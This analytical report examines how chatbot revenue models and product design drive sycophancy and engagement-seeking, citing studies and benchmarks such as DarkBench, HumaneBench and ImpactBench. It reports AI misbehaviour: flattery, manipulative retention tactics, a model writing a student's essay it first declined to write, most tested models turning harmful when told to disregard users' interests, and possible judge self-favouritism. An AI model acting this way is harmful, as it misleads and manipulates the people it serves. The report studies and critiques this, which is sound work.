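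3. From the uses that pass but would earn little, a funder picks 100 at random and promises to pay any developer who delivers proven benefits. Another 100 get no such promise.
4. Three years later, testers check which of the 200 exist as working products, how well they work and how many people use them.

Suppose developers have built 40 of the funded uses and 20 of the others. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, and the engineers had already shown that every use was feasible and wanted, so lack of revenue would be the likely reason for the missing products. If developers had built most of both groups, falling costs and general models would be enough to get the unfunded uses built. If they had built few of either, the obstacle would be something other than revenue, perhaps the difficulty of getting the tools to the people who need them.

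*Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* reports Finkelstein's estimate that companies spent only six cents more a year on vaccine research for each extra dollar of yearly revenue they expected. It adds that the increase came from large firms testing vaccines they had already discovered. The AI study should therefore record whether the promised payments produced new tools or only got old prototypes finished.

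The experiment would show whether money determines what gets built, but not whether profitable uses displace better ones. To test that, researchers would need laboratories' records of proposed projects, including rejected ones, and of the staff and computing power requested for each. They could then check whether companies rejected beneficial projects more often than nonprofit laboratories did, much as Budish and colleagues compared private and public funders. If OpenAI's staff follow Brockman's memo on revenue, the company may well have such records.

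## Does charging users instead of advertisers solve the problem?

Many critics of advertising would rather have people pay for chatbots, so that the company's income depends on its users. Charging users removes the advertisers' money, but ad-free chatbots are sycophantic too, and every pricing model lets the company earn more in some way that doesn't help the user.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, a February 2026 post on why Claude carries no ads, gives the example of a user who is sleeping badly. Suppose the best advice is to stop drinking coffee after lunch. A company paid by commission earns nothing from that advice and would earn more by recommending a mattress. A company that charges by the quantity of text earns more from a long survey of sleep research. A company that charges a flat monthly fee saves money by giving the short answer, but it also saves money by handing a harder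 case to a weaker model.

| Revenue model | The company earns more when | How this can help | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | People renew but use little | Short answers that solve the problem | Weaker models, tight limits, awkward cancellation |
| Pay per use | Customers process more text | No reason to ration hard work | Padded answers and needless steps |
| Per-seat licence | More employees have accounts | The seller loses if the customer cuts staff | Tools that need an operator for no good reason |
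| Payment by result | More jobs count as finished | Customers don't pay for failures | Easy jobs first, and people who gave up counted as satisfied |
| Sales commission | Users buy | Effort spent on finding a suitable product | Advice to buy when buying nothing is better |
| Advertising | Advertisers reach people who are ready to buy | Users pay no money | More ads, and more effort on topics that sell |

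A flat subscription is most profitable when people pay but rarely use the service, as many do, so it is less good for users than it looks. In 2006 Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that gym members who paid more than $70 a month went about four times a month, so each visit cost them over $17 when they could have bought passes at $10 a visit. Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney later studied subscribers whose payment cards had been replaced, which forced them to decide again whether to keep paying. They estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service.

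The harm a revenue model does also depends on whether the customer can check the work. A firm that pays per use can send the same 100 invoices to two models and compare their accuracy and cost, but someone asking about insomnia can't easily tell whether a long answer needed to be that long.

### How ads on one plan change the others

Companies can also charge some users and show ads to the rest, as OpenAI does. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a single chatbot company that chooses the quality, the number of ads and the price of every plan. Better quality costs more computing power. It also makes ads more valuable, because a model that understands a request well can match it to a better ad. But ads make the service less useful, for example because users trust it less and tell it less:

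Useful quality = quality supplied × (1 − δ × ad load)

User's benefit = value of one point of useful quality × useful quality − price

The ad load runs from 0 to 1, and δ (delta) is the share of quality that a full load of ads destroys. This δ is unrelated to the one in Acemoglu's formula.

The table applies the model to three users, using settings from one of the paper's illustrations (δ = 0.6). Quality runs from 0 to 100, and the table expresses the model's units as dollars a month.

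| User | Value of one point | Subscriptions only | Subscriptions and ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | $0.50 | No useful service | 8 points for $3.00, benefit $1.00 |
| Regular | $0.75 | 50 points for $31.25, benefit $6.25 | 24.5 points for $14.08, benefit $4.29 |
| Heavy | $1.00 | 100 points for $75.00, benefit $25.00 | 100 points for $78.75, benefit $21.25 |

Without ads, the company chooses not to sell casual users a cheap plan. A decent cheap plan would tempt regular and heavy users to downgrade, and the company would lose more from them than it gained from casual users. Ads change this calculation because each casual user then brings in advertising money as well as $3.

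The regular user gets a plan with some ads. Its price falls by about $17, but its value to that user falls by about $19. The heavy user gets the same ad-free service as before but pays $3.75 more, because the alternatives have become worse. Moving down to the regular plan would now leave this user with a benefit of only $10.41, compared with $18.75 if that plan had no ads. The plans just below the top one get worse in the same way, so the company can raise the top price without losing the customer.

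With these settings, users as a group are worse off, but the company gains more than they lose, so the sum of user benefit and company profit rises. Ji and colleagues prove that this sum rises whenever ad-free and partly ad-funded plans exist side by side. They also find that if advertisers pay more per view, the price of the ad-free plan goes up again.

The company in the model is a monopoly, which matters most for the heavy user. If a rival sold an equally good ad-free plan for $75, the company couldn't charge $78.75, however bad its own cheaper plans were. Ji and colleagues also assume that the company commits to its list of plans in advance and that users differ only in how much they value quality. They base a further assumption, that better service makes ads more valuable, on what technology companies say about their own ads.

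Some evidence suggests that companies have to worry about downgrades. In *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026) ran four experiments with 1,063 people on how they choose between AI plans. Adding one ad-supported plan led free users to move up to it, but paying users also moved down to it. Offering two such plans, one free and one with a low fee and fewer ads, still attracted free users but kept more subscribers. OpenAI also has two plans with ads, Free and Go.

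### Would a limit on ads help?

Ji and colleagues find cases in which users are better off when a regulator sets a moderate limit on the ad load of every plan than when it bans ads or sets no limit. In their worked example, a full load of ads reduces a plan's usefulness by 90%. If users' total benefit under a ban is 100, it is 76 with no limit and 118 when plans can carry up to 78% of the full load.

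Users keep a tenth of the quality the company supplies at full load and about three tenths at 78% of full load. At the lower load, each ad-funded plan earns less, so the company supplies less quality, but some of the cheaper plans still become more useful. Heavy users then have better alternatives, so the company has to leave them a better deal.

A tighter limit can undo this gain. Once ads no longer pay for casual users' service, the company withdraws it, and users' total benefit falls. The benefit rises again as the limit approaches a ban, because the middle plans recover, so a strict limit can be worse for users than a ban.

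A slight limit lowers users' total benefit if some people still get no useful service. In the three-user example, anyone who values a point of quality at less than 25 cents gets nothing, so a slight limit would harm users as a group. A complete ban would raise their total benefit, but the casual user would lose the service altogether.

The case for a moderate limit depends on ads doing a lot of damage. Ji and colleagues' proof that a slight limit can help users covers only cases where a full load of ads destroys more than five eighths of a plan's usefulness. Labelled boxes below an answer probably do far less damage. The nearest evidence comes from Facebook. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide ads from some of their 1,810 participants. Hiding 82% of the ads raised the time people spent on Facebook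 by only 6% and didn't change how much money they wanted in return for giving it up for four weeks. Ads inside a chatbot's answers could do more damage than ads in a feed, so a limit makes more sense for them than for separate boxes.

In the model, cheaper computing helps users without any regulation. The company improves its plans and puts fewer ads on the middle ones, because ads take away more value from a more useful plan. In one numerical case, halving the cost of quality raised the company's advertising revenue by 3.6%, even though no user saw more ads. However, OpenAI is still looking for new places to put ads. In October it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a prompt, according to *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026). That test alone doesn't show whether the average user sees more ads than before.

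### When an ad costs the company a subscriber

A company that hopes to sell subscriptions has its own reason to hold back. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a company that decides, question by question, whether to show a free user an ad. In their model, ad-free answers build up a good experience that makes people stay and eventually subscribe, while repeated ads drive some of them away. The company should show an ad only if:

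chance the user reads the answer × ad revenue ≥ discount factor × future value lost by showing the ad

Suppose an ad for running shoes earns five cents if the user reads the answer, which happens 80% of the time, so the ad is worth four cents. Suppose also that an ad-free answer makes the user 0.05 percentage points more likely to buy a subscription that will earn the company $100. That is worth five cents, or 4.75 cents after discounting, so the company should leave the ad out. If the question is about mortgages and the ad earns 20 cents, it is worth 16 cents and the company should show it.

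This restraint protects likely subscribers best. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for it, and showing ads to somewho would never subscribe can't lose the company a subscription. Those users can still leave, so the company has some reason to be careful with them, but a weaker one. In the main version of the model, repeated ads can also push people towards subscribing, which would give a company a reason to make its free plan irritating.

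Zhang and colleagues also ask when the most profitable choice is the best one for society, counting the user's benefit as well as the company's. They prove that the two choices agree whenever one option is more profitable than the other by a large enough margin, and conclude that they can differ only when the company is close to indifferent. But with the discount factor of 0.95 used in their simulations, the margin has to be at least 40 times the largest benefit a user can get from a single answer. If that benefit is ten cents, the margin must be at least $4 on one question. ChatGPT's ads earn less than $2 per user in a whole year, so the proof would hardly ever apply to a decision to show an ad. The two choices may still agree below that margin, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

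### Competition and gullible users

In Zhang and colleagues' model, stronger rivals push the company towards ad-free answers. This result depends partly on their assumption that rivalry makes ad-free answers more valuable in the long run. Competition does less good in Acemoglu and colleagues' platform model because some of the users there trust ads too much and stay, whereas users in Zhang and colleagues' model dislike ads and leave.

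Suppose a product suits half of all users, and its ads make a good impression on everyone it suits and on 40% of those it doesn't. Out of 100 users, 70 get a good impression, and the product suits 50 of them. A careful user who gets a good impression concludes there is a 71% chance the product suits them, while a naive user feels certain. If a suitable product is worth $100, the careful user will pay up to $71 and the naive user up to $100, so a seller with many naive customers can raise the price for everyone.

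In this model, both naive and careful users are worse off when the platform earns from ads than when it charges a subscription. The platform is also more likely to choose advertising when its ads mislead more people, because misleading ads sell more. Offering both an ad-funded plan and a paid plan makes things worse, because it separates the naive users, who take the ads, from the careful ones, who pay. ChatGPT offers both kinds of plan, although a poor student may choose the one with ads because they can't afford the other, not because they are naive.

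In simulations based on their Facebook experiment, however, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that users were better off with ads than with a subscription, because a monthly fee drives away far more people than ads do. When the simulated users could choose, only about 17% paid to avoid ads. But the simulations hold the quality of the content fixed, and critics worry largely that advertising lowers it. The experiment also couldn't detect the harm that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, since someone who buys the wrong product because of an ad they trusted has no reason to spend less time on Facebook.

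Which of these views is right for chatbots depends largely on whether users can recognise a sales pitch. In the e-book experiment, most of the people a chatbot steered towards sponsored books did not suspect it. Competition could discipline a company that shows too many labelled ads, but it would do little against ads that users mistake for advice.

### The argument from access

OpenAI's main defence of advertising is that it lets more people use AI. The company says ads help pay for the computing behind its Free and Go plans, and so support higher limits and better models for people who pay little or nothing. By October 2026 ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Anthropic mocked ads in chatbots in commercials at the 2026 Super Bowl. According to AIChief, a technology news site, Altman called Anthropic "dishonest" and accused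 it of selling an expensive product to "rich people". He added that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the whole United States.

The casual user in Ji and colleagues' model supports this argument, since that user is left with nothing under subscriptions alone. Ji and colleagues compare advertising with a subscription business that can cover its fixed costs, but note that a company with huge computing bills might not survive on subscriptions alone. If so, the heavy user's extra $3.75 would be the price of having the service at all.

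ChatGPT's history somewhat weakens the argument that free access depends on advertising. ChatGPT was free for more than three years before it carried ads, because investors and paying customers covered the cost. Advertising may help to sustain free access now that investors want profits, but the cost of a given level of performance is also falling quickly, which makes a basic free plan cheaper to support without ads.

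Advertising also funds access unevenly, because advertisers pay most to reach people with money to spend. In the last three months of 2023, Facebook earned $68.44 per user in the United States and Canada but $5.52 in Asia and the Pacific. If ChatGPT follows the same pattern, ads will pay for generous free plans in the United States long before they do in Tanzania, unless OpenAI uses revenue from richer countries to subsidize poorer ones.

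Anthropic offers a free plan too, and says it is investing in its smaller models to keep that plan up to date. It may also consider cheaper subscriptions and regional prices, which would help people who can afford a few dollars a month but not those who can't pay at all.

### What the companies promise

Both companies have made public promises about advertising, and both had commercial reasons to make them.

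Anthropic promised in February that Claude would remain free of ads, sponsored links and paid product placements. It argues that even separate, labelled ads would give it a reason to increase the time people spend with Claude, when the most useful conversation may be short. The promise costs Anthropic little, because businesses supply most of its revenue. At ChatGPT's rate of less than $2 in ad revenue per user each year, even 100 million users would bring in less than $200 million. The promise also helps Anthropic market Claude against a rival that sells ads.

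Anthropic hasn't promised to stay ad-free permanently, only to explain itself if that changes: "Should we need to revisit this approach, we'll be transparent about our reasons." WhatsApp's founders explained in 2012 why they didn't sell ads, but Meta, which later bought the company, began showing them in the app in 2025. Platform Papers' *Advertising is an emergent property* argues that successful platforms often avoid ads at first and adopt them once they mature, because prominence on a crowded platform becomes valuable. This pattern is less conclusive because it is drawn from platforms that did adopt ads, and it doesn't fit Wikipedia, which still has none.

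Anthropic's planned share offering will test the promise. New shareholders may ask why a company with such large computing commitments refuses a source of income that grew from nothing to a $2 billion run rate at its rival in nine months. Anthropic can easily withdraw a statement on its website, so the promise would be more credible if the company wrote it into its charter or its customer contracts.

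Shopping may test this model sooner. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings, and its principle is that the user, not an advertiser, should start them. A commission on a purchase the user asked for would fit that principle, and the post doesn't mention commissions. Anthropic says Claude's only incentive today is to be helpful, but a commission would give the company a reason to prefer one shop over another.

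In its list of principles, OpenAI promises that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* reports that the company took the same position in 2025, before it sold ads, when it told users to use ChatGPT when it is helpful and "not use it when it isn't". Keeping this promise costs OpenAI fairly little revenue, because ChatGPT's advertisers mostly pay for clicks and purchases. OpenAI can still optimise for return visits, which it treated as a key measure of success in 2025, or for the number of conversations that lead to a sale. The same list also includes a promise to put users' trust and experience above revenue, which Brockman's December memo on revenue will make harder to honour.

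OpenAI also says it will always offer some way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan. It could keep this promise with a single expensive plan, and *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that OpenAI has left open the possibility of ads on other paid plans. In August, when ads reached most of Europe, they were still limited to the Free and Go plans.

People on the Free plan can already turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. This helps users who can't afford $20 a month, but how much it helps depends on how many messages they lose. Ads earn OpenAI about half a cent per user per day. If a reply costs a tenth of a cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, cutting five messages a day would roughly cover the missing revenue. Cutting 20 would penalize users for refusing ads, and the penalty would fall hardest on people who rely on ChatGPT most and can't pay for it.

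## What can designers change in the product?

A company that wants its chatbot to flatter people less has to change the chatbot itself, because changing who pays won't stop the flattery. Preventing advertisers' bids from influencing the answers won't stop it either, since no advertiser asked for it. Designers can change what the model learns from, how its conversations run, and which tests a new version must pass before release.

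### Asking for the rating later

Users usually rate advice before they know whether it was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats that early rating as a forecast. If a chatbot tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, the shopper rates the chatbot on how good they expect the television to be, so the chatbot can get a higher rating by raising their expectations.

Their remedy, hindsight feedback, moves the rating to a point after the consequences are known. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, so they simulate them:

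1. The chatbot advises a simulated shopper who needs a particular feature.
2. The shopper buys one of three products, or nothing.
3. The simulation reveals whether the product has the feature, ignoring anything the chatbot said about it.
4. The shopper compares two such episodes and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to behave as it did in the preferred episode.

Step 3 is important because the chatbot can't influence the simulation's errors. Even if the simulation is wrong about televisions, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the shopper.

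Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
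|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The benefit score is −1 for a product that lacks the feature, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. People who used the model trained on immediate ratings scored below 0 on average, so they did worse than if they had bought nothing.

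A company that looked only at the first row would see no reason to prefer the honest model, but also almost no disadvantage in choosing it. A shop that refunds returned goods would soon notice the difference, but a chatbot company that earns its money from clicks might not.

Hindsight training reduced flattery less. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the model's score fell only from 68.5% to 66.7%. The shopping task also suits the method unusually well, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. It is much harder to simulate whether a friend will forgive an angry message, and a simulation based on mistaken ideas about friendship would train a chatbot to give sincere but bad advice.

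### A mode trained for well-being

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls on every provider to offer at least one mode optimised for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would opt in and choose the model's role: a concierge that carries out the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them.

One example is a person who keeps asking an AI whether someone's ambiguous romantic signals mean anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship. Rating each reply on its own won't detect this harm.

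The paper suggests several training signals that might help. The cheapest comes from scoring each reply for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. A more expensive one comes from training another model to predict how a conversation will turn out from only part of it. The most expensive comes from asking people later which conversations they regret.

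Providers would also have to disclose what they optimise each mode for, whether engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. After each update, they would rerun the same scenarios and publicly report whether the model had become more agreeable. That test might well have detected the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

One objection is paternalism, since somebody has to decide what is good for the user. Anderson and colleagues answer that the user picks the mode, can overrule the model and can leave at any time. When the model disagrees, it has to explain why by citing evidence or the user's stated goals. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want auditors to check those too.

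This answers the charge of coercion fairly well, but the people who most enjoy flattery can simply ignore the new mode. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment gives some reason for optimism, because participants who received a tool for limiting their phone use did use it. But Anderson and colleagues report no test of a well-being mode, so its appeal to ordinary users is a guess.

### Endings, breaks and study modes

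Designers could make some changes without a new theory of well-being, such as having a chatbot stop when it has finished. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models in simulated conversations and found that they refrained from inviting further contact in only 1.7% of them. The simulated users had instructions to provoke these invitations, so models may do better in ordinary use.

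Designers could let the model end a reply with a question only when the answer would change what it does next or help the user learn. Banning all closing questions would be a mistake, because tutors teach by asking them.

Companion apps could say goodbye when a user does. Judging from the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, an app would lose very little if it stopped begging users to stay. Companies would be more tempted to keep the hint that the app has one more thing to say, because it held people for longer and didn't seem to make them more likely to quit. A rule against emotional appeals would miss this tactic, since it works on curiosity.

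OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in 2025, but evidence from gambling suggests their effect may be modest. In 2015 Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied pop-up messages shown to people who had just played 1,000 online slot games in a row. A plain message stopped 0.67% of them, and a longer one that also said few people play for so long stopped 1.39%. A reminder that users can dismiss with one click costs the company almost nothing and may have almost no effect, although someone chatting about a holiday is probably easier to interrupt than a gambler on their thousandth game.

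Study modes give hints instead of answers, an approach that largely prevented the loss of learning in the Turkish maths trial. Keeping the mode on is difficult. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in".

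ImpactBench tested the ordinary model, not the study modes that some companies offer. But a student who can switch a study mode off will be most tempted to do so the night before an essay is due. A school that buys the software can lock the setting, so study modes should work better when someone other than the student pays.

### Testing for manipulation

Companies that adopt these designs, and outsiders, need a way to check whether they work. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test chatbots for six kinds of bad behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products and fostering friendship to keep users coming back. In one prompt, a user asks the chatbot to talk to them every day. Meta's Llama 3 70B replied that it would be delighted, while Claude 3 Opus said it couldn't commit to that.

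Three models then marked each kind of behaviour as present or absent in every reply. The paper's headline figure, that the behaviour appeared in 48% of cases across 14 models, comes from GPT-4o's judgements. For the same replies, Gemini 1.5 Pro marked it as present in 43% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 32%.

The three models used as judges were also among the 14 being tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found retention tactics in 12% of its own replies, while the other two judges found them in 41% and 42% of those replies. It also found fewer retention tactics than they did in every other model's replies, so favouritism towards itself doesn't explain the whole gap. All three judges gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest overall rate of manipulation, which suggests that the test is better at comparing models than at measuring how much they manipulate.

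The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. A more lasting weakness of the method is that many of the retention prompts come from lonely people asking for a friend, and a judge can't easily distinguish a kind reply from a tactic to keep them talking. Kran and colleagues also write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but one can't tell from a biased reply whether anyone intended the bias.

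HumaneBench, a test from the company Building Humane Technology, adds a check on how easily good behaviour breaks down. Its developers ran 15 models through 800 scenarios and scored them on eight principles, such as respect for the user's attention (Rumage, 2025, *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*). They tested each model with its normal settings, then with instructions to follow the principles, and then with instructions to disregard them.

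All 15 models tested behaved acceptably with normal settings, but 67% turned harmful when told to disregard people's interests, according to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still behaved well under that instruction. A firm that builds a companion app on another company's model writes its own instructions, and most of these models would have followed bad ones. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also two of the three models that scored the results.

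ImpactBench applies criteria from HumaneBench and 25 other sources to models from 2026. On the HumaneBench criteria, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 64% of conversations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 34%. ImpactBench uses longer conversations in which the simulated user keeps pushing, so these figures don't show that chatbots have got worse since 2025.

ImpactBench has the same problem with its judge. GPT-5.6 Luna did the scoring and came second overall, just behind another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. A fairer judge would solve only part of the problem, because human experts also disagree. When they reviewed conversations against four HumaneBench criteria, pairs of experts agreed 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the criterion. They agreed least about whether a chatbot was helping someone learn.

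Companies could also train their models on the tests, as Kran and colleagues suggest for DarkBench. This might make a model less manipulative in general, or only teach it to recognise prompts like those in the tests. To find out which, a company would need to test the model on prompts it had kept out of training.

### What if a rival doesn't follow?

A company can reverse any of these choices with its next update. Anderson and colleagues expect product features such as reminders to erode if training still rewards approval. Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that holds back may lose users to one that doesn't.

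Suppose two companies each earn $10 million a month when both let conversations end naturally. Either could push users to keep talking, at a cost of $2 million a month in computing and annoyed customers. If only one pushes, it takes $4 million of business from the other. The table shows each company's monthly profit in millions of dollars, with company A's first.

| | No later benefit | Restraint earns $3 million later |
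|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10, 10 | 13, 13 |
| A pushes, B holds back | 12, 6 | 12, 9 |
| A holds back, B pushes | 6, 12 | 9, 12 |
| Both push | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |

In the first column, A earns more by pushing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A earns $12 million by pushing instead of $10 million, and if B pushes, A earns $8 million instead of $6 million. The same is true of B, so both push and earn $8 million each, although each would earn $10 million if neither pushed.

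The second column assumes that each month of holding back also earns a company $3 million later, because users who would have grown tired of the product stay. Holding back then earns more whatever the rival does, either $13 million instead of $12 million or $9 million instead of $8 million. Any later benefit above $2 million would have the same effect, because pushing otherwise earns $2 million more than holding back.

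The company has to count the later benefit, though. If the $3 million arrives after a year, it is still worth about $2.7 million at a 10% discount rate, which is enough. But a manager whose bonus depends on the next six months would count none of it and would push.

Restraint can also survive without a later benefit if the companies watch each other. A company that starts pushing gains $2 million a month until its rival does the same, and then loses $2 million a month compared with mutual restraint. If the rival responds within a month, pushing soon stops being worthwhile. If the rival takes a year to notice, the first company has made an extra $24 million. Training rewards and user tests are private, so published results from tests like ImpactBench could help rivals notice sooner. Watching each other gets harder with many companies, and a legal duty binding them all would make it less necessary.

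### Does less use now bring more use later?

*A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (Bellan, 2025) quotes Erika Anderson, the founder of Building Humane Technology: "addiction is amazing business". Some long experiments on older platforms suggest that restraint can be good business too. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these experiments, and was written after a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

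| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality checks on posts, including one against clickbait | Views of posts were up about 0.4% after a month | Activity was lower after two years |

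YouTube had a similar experience in 2012, when it began ranking videos by watch time as well as clicks. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), clicks fell at first, but more users stayed in the long run. In each of these cases, a company that stopped measuring after a few weeks would have concluded that the better design was bad for business.

But the workshop's participants largely agreed that such reversals are rare, and that published work makes them seem more common because they make interesting stories. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 tests and found that the decision after two weeks would have been the same as after two months 95% of the time. On this evidence, a company that finds that restraint reduces use should usually expect the loss to last.

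That conclusion is less gloomy for chatbots for two reasons. Most industry tests last two weeks or less, and even the Netflix comparison stopped at two months, so neither could have caught a reversal that took a year, as Facebook's did. The reversals that the experts did recognise also tended to involve content quality. Flattery and teasing sign-offs seem closer to clickbait than to a change in button colour, so limiting them may be one of the exceptions. A chatbot company could test this by letting conversations end naturally for a random group of users for a year and publishing how many of them stayed.

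Even a good result would help only some users. In the Facebook and YouTube experiments, the gentler design benefited the companies because people ended up using the product more. A companion app that charges by the message would not benefit in this way from helping a compulsive user cut down for good.

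## Which market arrangements would reward better outcomes?

When helping users costs a company money, someone has to pay the company for something else, tax its current earnings, or give its owners the power to accept lower earnings.

### Paying for results

When a buyer pays only for finished work, the seller gains nothing by padding answers or stretching out conversations, but it may collect money for failures that look like successes. Intercom, for example, counts a query as resolved if the customer confirms it or leaves without asking for more help. If 400 customers leave silently and a quarter of them gave up in frustration, the buyer pays 99 cents each for 100 failures. The buyer could instead contact a random sample of customers a few days later and pay for the share who still consider the matter settled.

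Some results can't be measured even later. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why this makes bonuses risky. People with several duties divide their effort among them, so a bonus for one duty draws effort away from the others. For example, a school might hire a company to build an AI tutor that raises test scores and also teaches pupils to study alone, a skill the school's tests don't capture.

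| Engineers' work | Value of test gains | Value of independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five on each goal | $70,000 | $70,000 | $140,000 |
| All ten on test scores | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

With a flat fee, the company earns the same however it assigns its engineers, so it has no financial reason to depart from what the school asked. If the school adds a bonus of 50 cents for each dollar of test gains, the company earns an extra $35,000 by splitting its engineers and an extra $50,000 by putting them all on test scores. That second choice raises measured results by 43% but reduces the total benefit by 29%.

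Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat fee can be best even when part of the job is easy to measure. A flat fee works only if the seller does decent work without a bonus, out of professional pride or the hope of having the contract renewed. They also suggested separating the duties, so a school might pay one supplier by results for spelling drills and pay another a fixed fee for everything else.

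American schools tried payment by result around 1970. In Texarkana, Dorsett Educational Systems agreed to a fee that depended on pupils' test gains, and evaluators found that it had put test questions into its lessons. The federal government then ran a trial with six companies in 18 school districts, and pupils taught by the companies did about as well as comparison pupils. Payment by result is likely to suit AI services that process invoices or reset passwords much better than those that offer tutoring or companionship.

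### Promising to buy

An advance market commitment is meant for products that nobody makes because the people who need them can't pay. Donors promise to top up the price of any product that meets a published standard. If nobody makes one, the donors keep their money.

The best-known case is a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion through Gavi, an organisation that buys vaccines for poor countries. Gavi wanted 200 million doses a year. A supplier that promised 15% of that, or 30 million doses a year, for ten years could collect 15% of the fund, or $225 million. This paid for a top-up of $3.50 a dose on about 64 million of its 300 million doses. In return, the supplier agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for the rest. The early money helped cover the cost of factories, and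 the price cap kept the vaccine affordable after the fund ran out.

Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of those children would have received the vaccine anyway. GSK and Pfizer already had vaccines on or near the market when the programme began, so the case is weak evidence that a commitment can produce an invention, though it is good evidence that one can expand supply.

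An equivalent for AI tutoring would need to specify at least:

- The product, such as a Hausa reading tutor for children aged seven to nine that runs on a cheap phone without a connection.
- The proof, such as a randomised trial by evaluators whom the developer doesn't choose, with a reading test a year later and no AI in the room.
- The price, for example $10 a pupil for the first two million pupils and no more than $3 after that. A fund of $14 million would cover the $7 top-up.
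- Real demand. Schools would pay the $3 themselves, so a developer couldn't collect the top-up for a tutor that nobody wanted.
- Limits on other income, including bans on advertising and on selling pupils' data.

An AI tutor that works in a trial may fail in schools where teachers are overstretched or children share phones, whereas a vaccine that works in one clinic will usually work in the next. A fund that pays for AI tutors would therefore have to keep testing pupils after the trial and hold back part of the payment until it had the results.

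A commitment for care would be harder to write. If a fund paid for every pensioner whose loneliness score fell, a developer might build an AI companion that coaxed people into cheerful answers. The fund could require that visits from family and carers don't decline, and interview pensioners again six months after they stop using the product. If those checks proved too weak, it would probably be safer to pay a flat fee for a service that pensioners and their carers chose.

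Rich countries may not need a special fund, because their governments already buy so much teaching and care. Acemoglu and colleagues note that public insurance pays for 43% of American health spending, and that public money covers 92% of school spending. They cite a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic records. About 10% of hospitals had them before the law, and nearly all did within a decade.

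That law also shows how procurement can go wrong. It was very good at getting hospitals to install software, but when Christine Sinsky and colleagues observed 57 American doctors for a 2016 study, the doctors spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. The law isn't to blame for all of that paperwork, but a government that paid hospitals simply for having AI could end up with AI that nurses and doctors find a burden.

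### Nine policies for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies for steering AI towards tools that make human expertise more valuable. One is to use public purchasing to support staff. Together, the policies would change five incentives.

| Incentive | Policies | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| What buyers ask for | Set goals for AI in health care and education; build AI expertise in government; loosen licensing rules | Hospitals and schools buy tools that let staff do more, and the law lets staff use them |
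| What developers get money to try | Research grants; prize-style competitions | More work on AI that collaborates with people |
| What employers save by automating | Equal taxes on labour and on equipment or software | Employers stop replacing workers just to save tax |
| Whom start-ups build for | Antitrust enforcement | Start-ups depend less on selling to, or being bought by, large automation companies |
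| What workers can refuse or charge for | A stronger voice for workers; protection against expertise theft | Employers and AI companies bargain for data and for the right to monitor staff |

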